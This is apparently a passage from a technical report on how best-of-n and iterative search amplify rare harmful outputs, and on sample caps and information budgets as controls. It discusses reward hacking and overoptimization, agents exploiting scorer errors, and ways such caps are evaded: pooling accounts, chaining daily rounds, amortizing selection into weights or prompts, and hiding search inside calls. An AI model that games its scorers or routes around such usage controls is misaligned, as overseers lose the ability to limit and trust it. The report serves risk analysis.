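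On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing and other tools, the agent added a step that answered from a summary of the evidence. This fixed five tasks and broke four. The agent then restricted the step to cases where the program had no usable answer, and the pass rate rose from 45 to 57.5 percent. Each evaluation covered 40 tasks, so the pass-or-fail results could convey up to 40 bits, enough to cancel a guarantee with a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure.

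The agent's document also lists when the scoring seems unreliable. Chen and colleagues include these notes to help the agent interpret results correctly, but the notes could also guide a search toward the scorer's errors. On all five benchmarks, the selected program did worse on new tasks than on the tasks used to guide the search. Selecting on a noisy score tends to produce such a drop, although differences between the sets of tasks may explain part of it.

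### Compounding over rounds

Suppose the chemist builds her catalyst from ten parts. For each part the model proposes ten versions, the simulator scores the unfinished compounds, and her program keeps the highest-scoring one. She makes 100 queries in all.

At each step, selection makes any particular version at most ten times as likely as it would be if the program picked at random. These factors multiply across steps, so selection can make a particular finished compound up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. If she had drawn 100 finished compounds independently and kept the best, the limit would have been a factor of 100.

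Suppose a compound is toxic only if it contains ten particular parts, each of which the model proposes 10 percent of the time. Without selection, the model assembles the compound once in ten billion attempts. If the simulator scores those parts highest, best-of-ten selection picks the required part 65 percent of the time at each step, and the chemist gets the toxic compound 1.4 percent of the time. With 100 independent draws of finished compounds, the risk would be at most one in 100 million.

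The bound of 10¹⁰ also holds for ten rounds in which the program pastes each winner into the next question, provided the loop is compared with one that pastes in a random candidate. Evolutionary search systems work similarly, often with many more rounds. If a program also passes on scores or runners-up, more information gets through and the bound is weaker.

Holding a tournament among independent draws doesn't compound the gains from selection. If the chemist split 100 finished compounds into ten groups, picked a winner from each and then compared the winners, she would still end up with the best of the 100. Compounding requires new candidates that build on earlier winners.

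Beirami and colleagues extended their analysis of best-of-n to selection block by block, and found that the KL bound grows linearly with the number of selections while the equivalent number of independent samples grows exponentially. *CoDe* (2025), which applies the method to image generators, gives the formula. For R rounds of best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most

R × (ln n − (n − 1)/n).

| How the chemist spends 100 queries | Largest possible rise in an output's probability | Upper bound on KL divergence |
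|---|---|---|
| 1 round of best-of-100 | 100 | 3.6 nats |
| 2 rounds of best-of-50 | 2,500 | 5.9 nats |
| 10 rounds of best-of-ten | 10¹⁰ | 14.0 nats |
| 50 rounds of best-of-two | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 9.7 nats |

Independent sampling would need about 3.4 million draws to reach a KL bound of 14.0 nats. Between the last two rows, the KL bound falls from 14.0 to 9.7 nats, but the largest possible rise in probability grows more than 100,000-fold.

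*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports upper bounds on the KL divergence for a language model that wrote its responses in blocks of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). The bound was 2.9 nats with two candidates per block and 27.7 nats with 16. Choosing among 16 whole responses would give at most 1.8 nats. The actual divergence may be well below these bounds.

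*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested compounding in a working system. Agents attempted 89 tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. At every turn, one model proposed four or eight actions, a second model picked one, and the computer carried out only that one. Runs averaged between 34 and 41 turns. With four candidates in each of 41 turns, the system considers only 164 actions, but selection could make a particular sequence of actions up to 4⁴¹, or about 5 × 10²⁴, times as likely.

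The gains were far smaller than that number implies. With four candidates per turn, the pass rate of the stronger generator, K2-Horizon, rose from 73.3 to 77.9 percent, and with eight it was 76.7 percent. The weaker generator, Qwen3.6, rose from 47.5 percent to 52.8 percent with four candidates and 55.2 percent with eight. The bound is the most a selector could do, and a selector that only roughly judges which action makes progress does much less. Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the agents had cheated to pass and found that cheating did not account for the gains. The huge factor therefore means that the number of candidates gives no assurance of safety, not that harm occurred. That assurance has to come from the selector or from other checks.

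A limit on compute would not separate choosing among candidates at each turn from choosing among complete attempts either. With four candidates per turn, K2-Horizon and its selector together generated 3.6 to 3.9 times as many tokens as K2-Horizon alone. Four complete independent attempts would use about four times as much compute as one, but keeping the best of them could raise a sequence's probability at most fourfold.

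### Results from adaptive data analysis

Statisticians have studied the same problem in the reuse of data. An analyst who tests hypotheses on a single dataset, using each result to choose the next hypothesis, will eventually find patterns that exist only in that dataset. Here the dataset is the scorer, and the scorer's errors are the random variation in the data.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, bounded the average error of the estimate that the analyst ends up reporting. If the individual errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's with standard deviation σ, the average error is at most

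σ√(2I),

where I is the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the estimates, measured in nats. It shows how strongly the choice depends on the values that the estimates happened to take. Choosing the highest of n estimates uses at most ln n nats, which gives the limit of σ√(2 ln n) that applies to independent samples.

Information adds up over successive rounds. Ten rounds of best-of-ten use at most 23 nats, so the chemist's simulator could overrate the winner by up to 6.8σ on average, compared with 3.0σ for 100 independent draws. Adaptive search therefore roughly doubles the limit for ordinary, light-tailed errors, but multiplies it by 100 million for rare failures.

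The gap between adaptive and fixed analyses widens as the number of queries grows. On a dataset with n records, the error after k adaptive queries can grow in proportion to √(k/n), while the error from picking the best of m fixed analyses grows only as √((ln m)/n). Ignoring constant factors, the error can reach about 32/√n for 1,000 adaptive queries, compared with 2.6/√n for 1,000 fixed analyses. Russo and Zou show that adding a suitable amount of random noise to each answer slows the growth to the fourth root of k, which gives about 5.6/√n for 1,000 adaptive queries.

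They also describe an information budget, which an analyst sets in advance and each answer partly uses up. Dwork and colleagues built a similar budget into an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst submits a result from her training data, and the algorithm compares it with the result from a hidden dataset. If the two figures roughly agree, it returns her own figure, so she learns only that her result holds up. If they disagree, it returns the hidden figure with some noise and deducts one unit from the budget. The number of queries it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden dataset, as long as disagreements are rare enough. A very large number of queries can therefore be safe if the analyst learns little from the answers.

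For rare catastrophes, a budget has to limit the worst case as well as the average. Dwork and colleagues point out that one bit of mutual information can make a very unlikely event much more likely. By their formula, a one-in-a-billion event could reach a probability of about 1.7 percent. Their stricter measure, max-information, is based on the largest factor by which any answer can change a probability. With one bit of max-information, the same event stays below two in a billion.

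### Amortization

Someone can also do the selection in advance by training a model to imitate it. The method in *BOND* trains a model so that one draw imitates the best of n draws from the original. Repeating the process compounds the selection, because the best of n draws from a perfect imitation is equivalent to the best of n² original draws. After M perfect rounds, one draw is equivalent to the best of nᴹ original draws. With n = 2, twenty perfect rounds would make one draw equivalent to the best of about a million, but a query counter would record only one query.

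Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to train the selection among candidates into the model itself. Drawing many candidates is expensive, and a voice assistant that compares complete answers can't start speaking until all of them are finished. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) does this with a dialogue model for these reasons.

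The same process can turn a predictor into a capable agent. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. A model trained on random players and asked to predict a winner's first pick will predict a diamond only a third of the time, because most random players who start with a diamond pick a heart later and lose.

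Suppose someone uses the model to play as a winner would, and retrains it on the resulting games. After opening with a diamond, the model always plays two more and wins. Each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond opening, so its probability rises from one in three to one in two, then two in three, then four in five. The chance of winning rises from 37.5 percent for the random players to 67 percent when the model first imitates winners, and to 90 percent after three rounds of retraining. Douglas and colleagues prove that under their assumptions such retraining converges on optimal play, although every round trains the model only to predict.

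Amortization is less complete in practice. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a coding model with a reward equal to the share of tests that its programs passed. On the CodeContests benchmark, the share of problems it solved in one attempt rose from 21.1 to 25.7 percent. This was still far fewer problems than the original model solved with 128 attempts, which was 54.1 percent. Training also reduced variety, and with 128 attempts the trained model solved only 51.6 percent. When the reward required passing every test, the single-attempt rate fell to 9.2 percent.

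In *Generative Value Classifier* (2026), a model trained to produce high-scoring actions directly eventually matched best-of-n on one simulated robot task, with a success rate of 96 percent. On another task, the trained model failed at every setting tried, while best-of-n succeeded 91 percent of the time. The extent to which this kind of training, called amortization, gets around a sample cap therefore varies by task.

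A developer can also increase the selection while obeying a cap. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a method that keeps best-of-n at a fixed n and trains the model to supply better candidates. This training changes the base distribution, on which every guarantee depends.

Even a prompt can store the results of a search, and anyone who reuses it gets the effect of the whole search with a single query. Wahi describes an automated search that revised a prompt to use vocabulary that an AI judge scored more highly. The pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not improve.

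### Search inside a single call

A single query may also involve an internal search. Before answering, a reasoning model can try several approaches in its written intermediate work and abandon those that seem to fail. A service can also run several attempts in parallel and return only one. If each call returns the best of 64 internal candidates, a cap of ten calls allows up to 640 candidates. If the internal search is adaptive, even the number of candidates understates the amount of selection.

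Internal sampling doesn't always involve selection. LawZero's design, for example, averages over its sampled explanations instead of keeping the highest-scoring one. A system that does select internally usually uses its own estimate of quality rather than the user's proxy score, so flaws in that estimate matter most.

The terminal experiment by Bhandari and colleagues shows how such a search can go unnoticed. With eight candidates per turn and Kimi-K3 as the selector, K2-Horizon proposed about 270 actions in an average run, but the computer carried out only 34. Without a selector, the same agent took about 70 turns. A log of executed commands would therefore show about half as much activity for the system that searched more. The company running the generator could notice the difference, because the generator's output rose from 72,000 to 334,000 tokens per attempt, but a high token count could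 also come from one long, careful answer.

### What a sound budget would have to count

Suppose a harmful output has a one-in-a-billion chance without selection, and a laboratory will accept a risk of one in 10,000. The laboratory can then allow selection to raise the probability 100,000-fold, which corresponds to 16.6 bits of feedback. It could use those bits in very different ways.

| Procedure | What the allowance covers |
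|---|---|
| One round of independent draws, keeping only the winner | 100,000 candidates |
| Successive rounds of best-of-ten | 5 rounds, or 50 candidates |
| Pass-or-fail answers that guide the search | 16 answers |
| Five-digit scores that guide the search | 1 answer |

A sound budget would therefore have to record the number of candidates drawn for each problem, including those drawn inside a call, the number of rounds in which results shaped new candidates, and the bits of score returned. It would also need a baseline that includes any selection already stored in the model or the prompt. These limits are strict because they assume the worst possible use of every bit. A laboratory could justify a larger allowance if it had good evidence about its scorer.

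The budget would also have to pool use across accounts and over time. If two accounts run separate searches, each within the 100,000-fold limit, the combined limit is only 200,000-fold. But if the second account starts from the first one's winner, the limits multiply to 10¹⁰-fold. Daily limits have the same weakness, because one round of best-of-ten a day also allows a 10¹⁰-fold rise after ten days if each round starts from the previous day's winner.

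A company that provides only the model can't keep such an account by itself. It can count the candidates it generates, but if the chemist scores them on her own computer, the company doesn't know how many bits her simulator returned. It can recognize rounds of feedback only when her questions quote or closely resemble earlier answers. Whoever controls the scorer can count the answers, round them, add noise and stop answering when the allowance runs out.

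## Experiments: how quality changes as the number of samples grows

Mathematical bounds limit the harm a given number of samples can do, but they don't show when an ordinary scorer starts to pick worse candidates. Researchers have measured this for language models by selecting answers with an imperfect scorer and then checking the selected answers with a better one.

### The gold-scorer experiment

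*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the experiment that most later work builds on. Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every number of samples, so the OpenAI researchers used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and they treated its scores as the truth.

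1. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters answered a broad range of written instructions.
2. The gold scorer marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.
4. They drew up to 1,000 answers to each instruction, kept the one with the highest proxy score, and recorded its gold score.

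The proxy score kept rising as n grew, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Averaged over many instructions, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain over a single draw, in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at the start, and β sets how fast the scorer's errors eat into the gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. They then drew up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats, and found that the formula had predicted the new results well.

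Larger proxies had lower values of β, and both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The size of the answering model mattered less, though the experiments tested only two sizes. The larger model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from selection than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

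Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, since independent Gaussian errors alone wouldn't cause it. For example, a proxy may learn to score longer answers higher and continue to do so after extra length has stopped helping.

Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a small proxy picked the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which had a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a remark about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's. Results for a single question can therefore vary widely around the smooth average, and the gold scorer also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between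 the gold scores and what people want.

### Turning the curve into a cap

The slope of the fitted curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at

d = α/2β,

where it equals α²/4β. The KL divergence there is α²/4β², and the best-of-n formula ln n − (n − 1)/n converts this into a number of samples. Unless n is very small, the best cap is close to e raised to the power 1 + α²/4β².

The table below uses illustrative values, with α = 1 throughout.

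| β | d at the peak | Best n | Gain at the peak | n at which the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 6 | 0.50 | 150 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 150 | 1.00 | 24 million |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 200 billion |

The best cap depends sharply on β. Raising β from 0.20 to 0.22 lowers the best cap from about 1,400 samples to about 475. A laboratory rarely knows β this precisely, because measuring it requires many of the true scores that the proxy was supposed to replace.

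However, choosing the wrong n can reduce the gain only slightly. The loss is β times the squared distance in d from the peak. If a laboratory assumes that β is 0.20 and allows 1,400 samples, but β is really 0.25, it gains 0.94 instead of 1.00. If it assumes 0.25 and stops at 150 samples, but β is really 0.20, it gains 1.20 instead of 1.25. Both caps are wrong by a factor of more than nine, but they lose only 4 to 6 percent of the available gain.

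Badly overrating the scorer does much more harm. If β is 0.50, the top-scoring of 1,400 samples is 0.63 standard deviations worse than a single draw. A cap of ten would do reasonably well in all three cases, capturing 97 percent of the available gain when β is 0.50, 83 percent when it is 0.25 and 72 percent when it is 0.20. A laboratory that knows little about its scorer therefore has good reason to choose a low cap if it wants better answers on average rather than one rare discovery.

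The curve applies only to independent draws. Gao and colleagues also optimized against the proxies with reinforcement learning, and found that both the gains and the later losses appeared at much larger KL divergences than with best-of-n. They conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare how much different methods optimize. The chemist couldn't use a peak measured with best-of-n to set the limit for a loop that pastes earlier winners into new questions.

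### Locating the peak with true scores

A laboratory that can obtain some true scores could look directly for the number of samples at which true quality peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called HedgeTune. It takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, ranks them by proxy score, and estimates how average true quality changes with rank. It then uses that estimate to calculate the n at which one more sample would stop helping.

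The method relies on a theorem that average true quality, as n grows, either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true score, which is too general. Suppose the good candidates are those whose proxy scores rank in the top 0.01 percent or between the top 1 percent and the top 10 percent. The chance that the sample with the highest proxy score is good is then 9 percent with one sample, 70 percent with 20, 6 percent with 500 and nearly 100 percent with 100,000. The theorem holds if true quality changes direction at most once as proxy rank rises. That is plausible for many scorers, but a laboratory would have to check it.

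Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, again using a large reward model as the source of truth. They trained small proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, sometimes after adding 25 percent noise to the labels. When quality rose and then fell, they could find the number of samples that gave the highest true score. When a proxy consistently preferred worse answers, the best cap was one sample, which means no selection at all.

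This kind of calibration works well when a fast proxy stands in for a slower automatic judge. It works less well for the chemist, because she needs a laboratory test to get each true score. If she tests 1,000 randomly drawn catalysts, on average only one will be in the top thousandth by simulator score, which is the region that matters most for a cap near 1,000.

Human ratings have the same cost problem. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast the gain from a modest number of items that several people have rated. For weak selection pressure, they derive the approximation

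gain ≈ A√KL + B·KL.

This has the same form as the fitted curve of Gao and colleagues, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. A depends on how closely human ratings follow the proxy score. B measures whether items with high proxy scores are better or worse than expected from that overall relationship.

Choi and colleagues tested the forecast on existing summaries, translations and stories with human ratings. They estimated A and B from 30 percent of the items, then gave more weight to high-scoring items among the rest and compared the change in average rating with the forecast. At a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, the average error was 4 to 17 percent of the average gain, depending on the dataset and scorer. Using both A and B instead of A alone reduced the error over the tested range by 6 to 34 percent.

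These ratings come from real people, so the results are more direct evidence about people's preferences than a gold reward model can provide. But the tested range is too narrow to set a sample cap, because the best of two draws already reaches about 0.19 nats. Choi and colleagues examined 2,101 best-of-n settings, and only four fell within 0.10 nats, all with two samples. They also warn that a negative B indicates slowing gains near the start and doesn't predict a later decline.

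B is hard to estimate even in this range. Its uncertainty interval included zero in 25 to 53 percent of the data splits, depending on the dataset. Small errors in B would also matter more as n grows. If the B term is 5 percent as large as the A term at 0.10 nats, then under the same formula it would be 38 percent as large for the best of 1,000 samples. A forecast can therefore be accurate for very gentle selection without showing which cap is best.

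### Selecting more cautiously

Instead of drawing fewer candidates, a laboratory could draw many and stop insisting on the one with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a theoretical reason to consider this. They bound how far best-of-n falls short of a good way of choosing answers by the sum of two terms. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are

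C/n + ε√n.

Here ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error on typical answers, and C measures how much more often the better method produces its answers than the base model does. More samples shrink the C/n term, because the model is more likely to have produced a good answer. They also increase the ε√n term, because there are more chances to select an answer that the scorer overrates.

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, the two terms are equal at about 100 samples, where each is 0.1. The best possible selection method would fall short by only about √C × ε, or 0.03. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases best-of-n can't match this even with the ideal n, because a larger n increases both the supply of good answers and the exposure to errors. But best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal when the better method makes no answer vastly more likely than the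 base model does.

Their alternative sets a threshold based on the scores of the sampled answers, ignores any answer below it, and accepts the others at random with a probability proportional to how far their scores exceed it. A setting c, separate from the number of samples, controls how cautious the rule is. The rule can multiply the probability of an answer by no more than about 1 + M/c, where M is the highest possible score. With M = 1 and c = 0.01, the limit is about 101 however many candidates the laboratory draws. Best-of-n would need a cap of 101 samples to give the same protection against rare failures.

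Smoothed selection, in which a candidate's chance of being chosen grows exponentially with its score, has a similar limit. If scores range from 0 to M and λ sets how strongly the rule favors high ones, then the largest possible increase in an output's probability is

n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−λM)).

Aminian and colleagues use the logarithm of this expression as a bound on the KL divergence. With M = 1 and λ = 4.6, the expression itself limits the increase in risk to a factor of about 91 for 1,000 candidates and near 100 for a million, so a laboratory could keep a large pool of candidates without accepting a thousandfold or millionfold increase.

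If the scorer is perfect, smoothing lowers quality because it sometimes passes over the best candidate. Aminian and colleagues tested smoothing on a 1-billion-parameter language model's answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, and used GPT-4o to judge how harmless the selected answers were. With a weak scorer, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and smoothing reduced the decline. The test was small and its measure of harm was rough. The judge's instructions gave a scale from 0 to 2 but then listed 1, 2 and 3 as the possible answers.

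Huang and colleagues tested their cautious rule on mathematics and science questions with known answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with the weakest of four scorers, the highest-scoring of 8,192 samples was 5.6 percent less accurate than a single draw, while the cautious rule was 0.9 percent more accurate. With a stronger scorer, both methods improved accuracy by about 12 percent. With the model Phi-3-Mini, the cautious rule had the higher average in eight of twelve comparisons (three sets of questions, each with four scorers), but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

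This comparison also favored the cautious rule, because Huang and colleagues tuned that rule but fixed best-of-n at 8,192 samples. A laboratory choosing between the cautious rule and a sample cap needs to know how well best-of-n does at its best n. Yu and colleagues note that for most models and scorers the cautious rule struggles to beat best-of-n at that n.

### A cap compared with caution

Yu and colleagues report results that allow a fairer comparison. Their method subtracts a penalty from each answer's score based on an estimate of how unfamiliar the answer is. To estimate unfamiliarity, they train a small network to reproduce the scorer's internal features on typical answers. If the network predicts those features badly for a new answer, the answer is probably unlike the typical ones, and the scorer's rating deserves less trust.

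The experiments used up to 512 answers per question from a language model with 3 billion parameters. The familiarity network was trained only on GSM8K questions, but it was also tested on harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Questions | Best-of-n at its best n | Best-of-n with 512 samples | Score minus penalty, 512 samples | Familiarity alone, 512 samples |
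|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

With 512 samples, subtracting the penalty beat plain best-of-n on all three sets. It also beat best-of-n with an ideal cap on GSM8K, but lost to it on the two harder sets. Ignoring the scorer and choosing the most familiar answer beat the ideal cap on all three sets, although the margins on GSM8K and MATH-500 were small compared with the uncertainty. The ideal cap was picked after seeing the results, an advantage no real laboratory would have.

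A cap and a penalty can work together. With the penalty and its own best n, selection scored 82.6 percent on GSM8K, 12.3 percent on MATH-500 and 18.5 percent on BigBench-Hard, beating capped best-of-n without the penalty on all three. Khalaf and colleagues found that smoothed selection with a well-chosen λ matched the peak quality of best-of-n with a well-chosen n. So when a laboratory has the data to choose either setting well, cautious selection adds little or a moderate amount to quality. Its main benefit is to reduce the damage from drawing too many samples.

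The benefit of penalizing unfamiliar samples depends on the penalty's weight and on how unfamiliarity is measured. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues varied the weight from zero to the point where the penalty replaced the score. Accuracy with 512 samples rose from 71.2 percent with no penalty to 81.0 percent at a weight of 0.8. When they measured unfamiliarity with the features of a random network instead of the scorer's own features, accuracy never exceeded 74.9 percent.

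Part of the improvement may come from penalizing answers that look unfamiliar, which is simpler than detecting bad reasoning. In one example, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. Yu and colleagues suggest that the missing format made it look unfamiliar. Favoring familiar answers helps on school mathematics, where correct solutions usually look alike. It could seriously hinder the chemist, because a really new catalyst may look as unfamiliar as a simulator error.

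The penalty also leaves the n-fold bound on rare disasters unchanged, because the procedure still keeps the highest-scoring candidate. If a toxic compound looks familiar, the penalty may make it more likely to be selected. Smoothed selection and the rule of Huang and colleagues tighten the bound. A provider can't make its users run either method, but it can limit how many samples it sells.

### Rare harms and hostile users

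These experiments measure the average quality of text or the share of correct answers. A hazardous plan that appeared once in a million answers could still matter, but it would barely change either measure. The tests by Khalaf and colleagues used about 10 million answers, so a one-in-a-million failure would appear around ten times, and the gold scorer would have to detect it. A peak in average quality therefore doesn't mark the point at which rare harms become likely.

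The test by Aminian and colleagues comes closest to misuse because its prompts were designed to elicit harmful answers, but its scorers were meant to favor harmless ones. A hostile user would instead select the harmful answers, and none of these experiments measured how quickly that kind of repeated sampling and selection succeeds.

Many hostile users can also keep drawing samples without quality starting to fall, because their score is nearly exact. For example, they can see whether a message got past a guardrail. In the fitted curve, β is then close to zero and the best n has no upper limit.

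The answering models in these sampling experiments were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues warn that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and that the curves may no longer hold for models that are. This warning applies less to a non-agentic AI, which would have no motive to manipulate a scorer if it works as designed.

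## Measurements: how many samples search systems need and what they cost

A sample cap has no effect on a search that finishes before reaching it. If the chemist's program finds an excellent catalyst among its first 50 candidates, a cap of 1,000 does not restrict it. Where a cap would start to restrict people and how much useful work it would then prevent depend on how many samples real searches use.

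### Repeated sampling and the price of a cap

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much language models gain from repeated attempts alone. They drew up to 10,000 independent answers to each problem and recorded coverage, the share of problems that at least one answer solved. On a set of programming-contest problems, coverage for the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02 percent with one attempt to 7.1 percent with 10,000. But the Pythia models solved none of those problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

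Brown and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of reported faults in real software projects. It fixed 15.9 percent of the faults with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43 percent in a single attempt. Current models are far stronger, but the shape of the curve still gives an idea of what a cap costs. Coverage c after k attempts often follows

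ln c = a·kᵇ,

where a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the task. A curve through the two SWE-bench results has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21, and it gives the estimates in the middle rows below.

| Cap on attempts | Share of faults fixed | Part of the gain from 250 attempts that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% (measured) | none |
| 10 | 32% | 40% |
| 50 | 44% | 71% |
| 100 | 50% | 84% |
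| 250 | 56% (measured) | all |

The curve is rough, giving 27 percent for five attempts where Brown and colleagues measured about 30 percent. But it suggests that a cap of 100 attempts would have been a modest loss for these users, while a cap of ten would have been a serious one.

In that test, a program could check each answer by running the software project's own tests. Without such a check, extra samples can help much less. On a set of mathematics problems, raising the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 increased the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of problems for which at least one sample was correct, from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But when Brown and colleagues picked the final answer by majority vote or with a reward model, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

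A cap of 100 samples would have reduced performance by less than one percentage point with an imperfect scorer and by more than 15 points with a perfect one. A laboratory therefore loses little by stopping early when its scorer is imperfect, which is when overoptimization is a danger.

A very low cap can also remove the whole benefit of selection. In the terminal experiment by Bhandari and colleagues, two candidates per turn gave about the same results as one.

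### How FunSearch works

Brown and colleagues drew every answer independently. Most systems for scientific search make better use of each sample by feeding earlier results back into new questions. An early example is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes its use on several open problems in mathematics. One was to find the largest possible cap set (a term unrelated to sample caps), which is a set of points with no three on a line, in a certain eight-dimensional grid. There are around 3 to the power of 1,600 possibilities, far too many to check one by one.

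FunSearch looks for a short program that builds a good set, instead of looking for the set directly.

1. A person writes an evaluator, which runs a program and scores its result, and supplies a simple starting program.
2. The software keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands. It picks one island and draws two programs from it, favoring those that are short and score well.
3. It puts the two programs into a prompt, with the lower-scoring one first, and asks a language model to write the next version.
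4. The evaluator runs the new program. The software discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid result, and otherwise stores it with its score.
5. From time to time the software deletes all programs on the worse half of the islands and restarts each of these islands with a copy of one of the best programs from the others.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times. Romera-Paredes and colleagues typically used 15 processes to draw programs from the model and 150 to evaluate them. The results took on the order of a million samples. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before.

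The language model in this loop only proposes code, so a non-agentic AI that can write short programs could replace it without any change to the loop.

### From a million samples to dozens

A cap of 10,000 samples per problem would have stopped FunSearch at about 1 percent of its usual search. Later systems needed far fewer.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, works on whole files of code, gives the model more feedback and benefits from stronger models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. The paper also reproduces a comparison in which FunSearch uses millions of samples, while thousands are enough for AlphaEvolve.

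Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve reduced the number of samples again. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) tested it on a problem from AlphaEvolve's list: place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's solution after evaluating fewer than 150 programs. It varies how strongly it favors the highest-scoring programs as starting points, rejects new programs that closely resemble old ones without evaluating them, and sends more requests to whichever language model has recently produced the largest improvements.

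ShinkaEvolve's result was only slightly higher than AlphaEvolve's. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) lists the previous record, from 2012, as 2.634, AlphaEvolve's result as 2.63586 and ShinkaEvolve's as 2.63598. The rules also differed slightly, since ShinkaEvolve's checker tolerated errors of up to one ten-millionth. Shrinking every circle by that amount would lower the total by less than 0.000003, so the tolerance doesn't explain the difference between the two results.

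The independent researcher Temoor Tanveer (2026) argues in *LEVI* that earlier systems waste samples because their stored programs become too similar. LEVI starts with a deliberately varied set of programs, including weak ones, and then keeps only the best program of each type. One test task was to schedule computing jobs on cheap cloud machines that the owner can reclaim at any time. LEVI came close to its best score after about 50 evaluations, while OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the AlphaEvolve type, needed more than 600 to approach the same level.

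The last column of the table shows how long each search would take at 100 queries a day, assuming one query per sample.

| System | Task | Samples or evaluations | Time at 100 queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch (2023) | Cap sets and similar problems | About 1 million | 27 years |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Mathematical constructions | Thousands | 10 days to 3 months |
| ShinkaEvolve (2025) | Packing 26 circles | Under 150 | 1.5 days |
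| LEVI (2026) | Scheduling cloud jobs | About 50 to near its best score | Half a day |

A rate limit that would have made FunSearch impractical would barely hinder LEVI. In tests by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve beat a published record sooner with 20 parallel processes than with two, but made more calls to the model in total. A rate limit would push users toward running fewer processes in parallel, which is slower but might save them money.

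### Better models or better search

The tasks differ, so the table can't show how much of the drop came from better models, better search or easier problems. Some experiments separate these causes.

Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on the same problem with two language models, one costing roughly 30 times as much per output token as the other. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls, and this ratio tended to grow on harder problems. Tanveer instead compared search systems that all used the same small model. The cloud-scheduling result comes from that comparison, so better search alone reduced the number of evaluations about twelvefold. On a second task, ordering database transactions, LEVI scored higher in its first 100 evaluations than any competitor did in 750.

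On this evidence, the choice of search procedure has saved more samples than the choice of model, but the comparison is limited because Tanveer tested his own system and ran each system only three times per task. A stronger model can also solve problems that a weaker model never solves, a benefit that sample counts don't measure. The cheap model in the AlphaEvolve experiments couldn't find the most elaborate constructions for one harder problem. When Tanveer removed the larger model from LEVI on a task of balancing load across processors, the score stopped at 57.2 instead of reaching 63.9, because the small model kept producing variations of one design.

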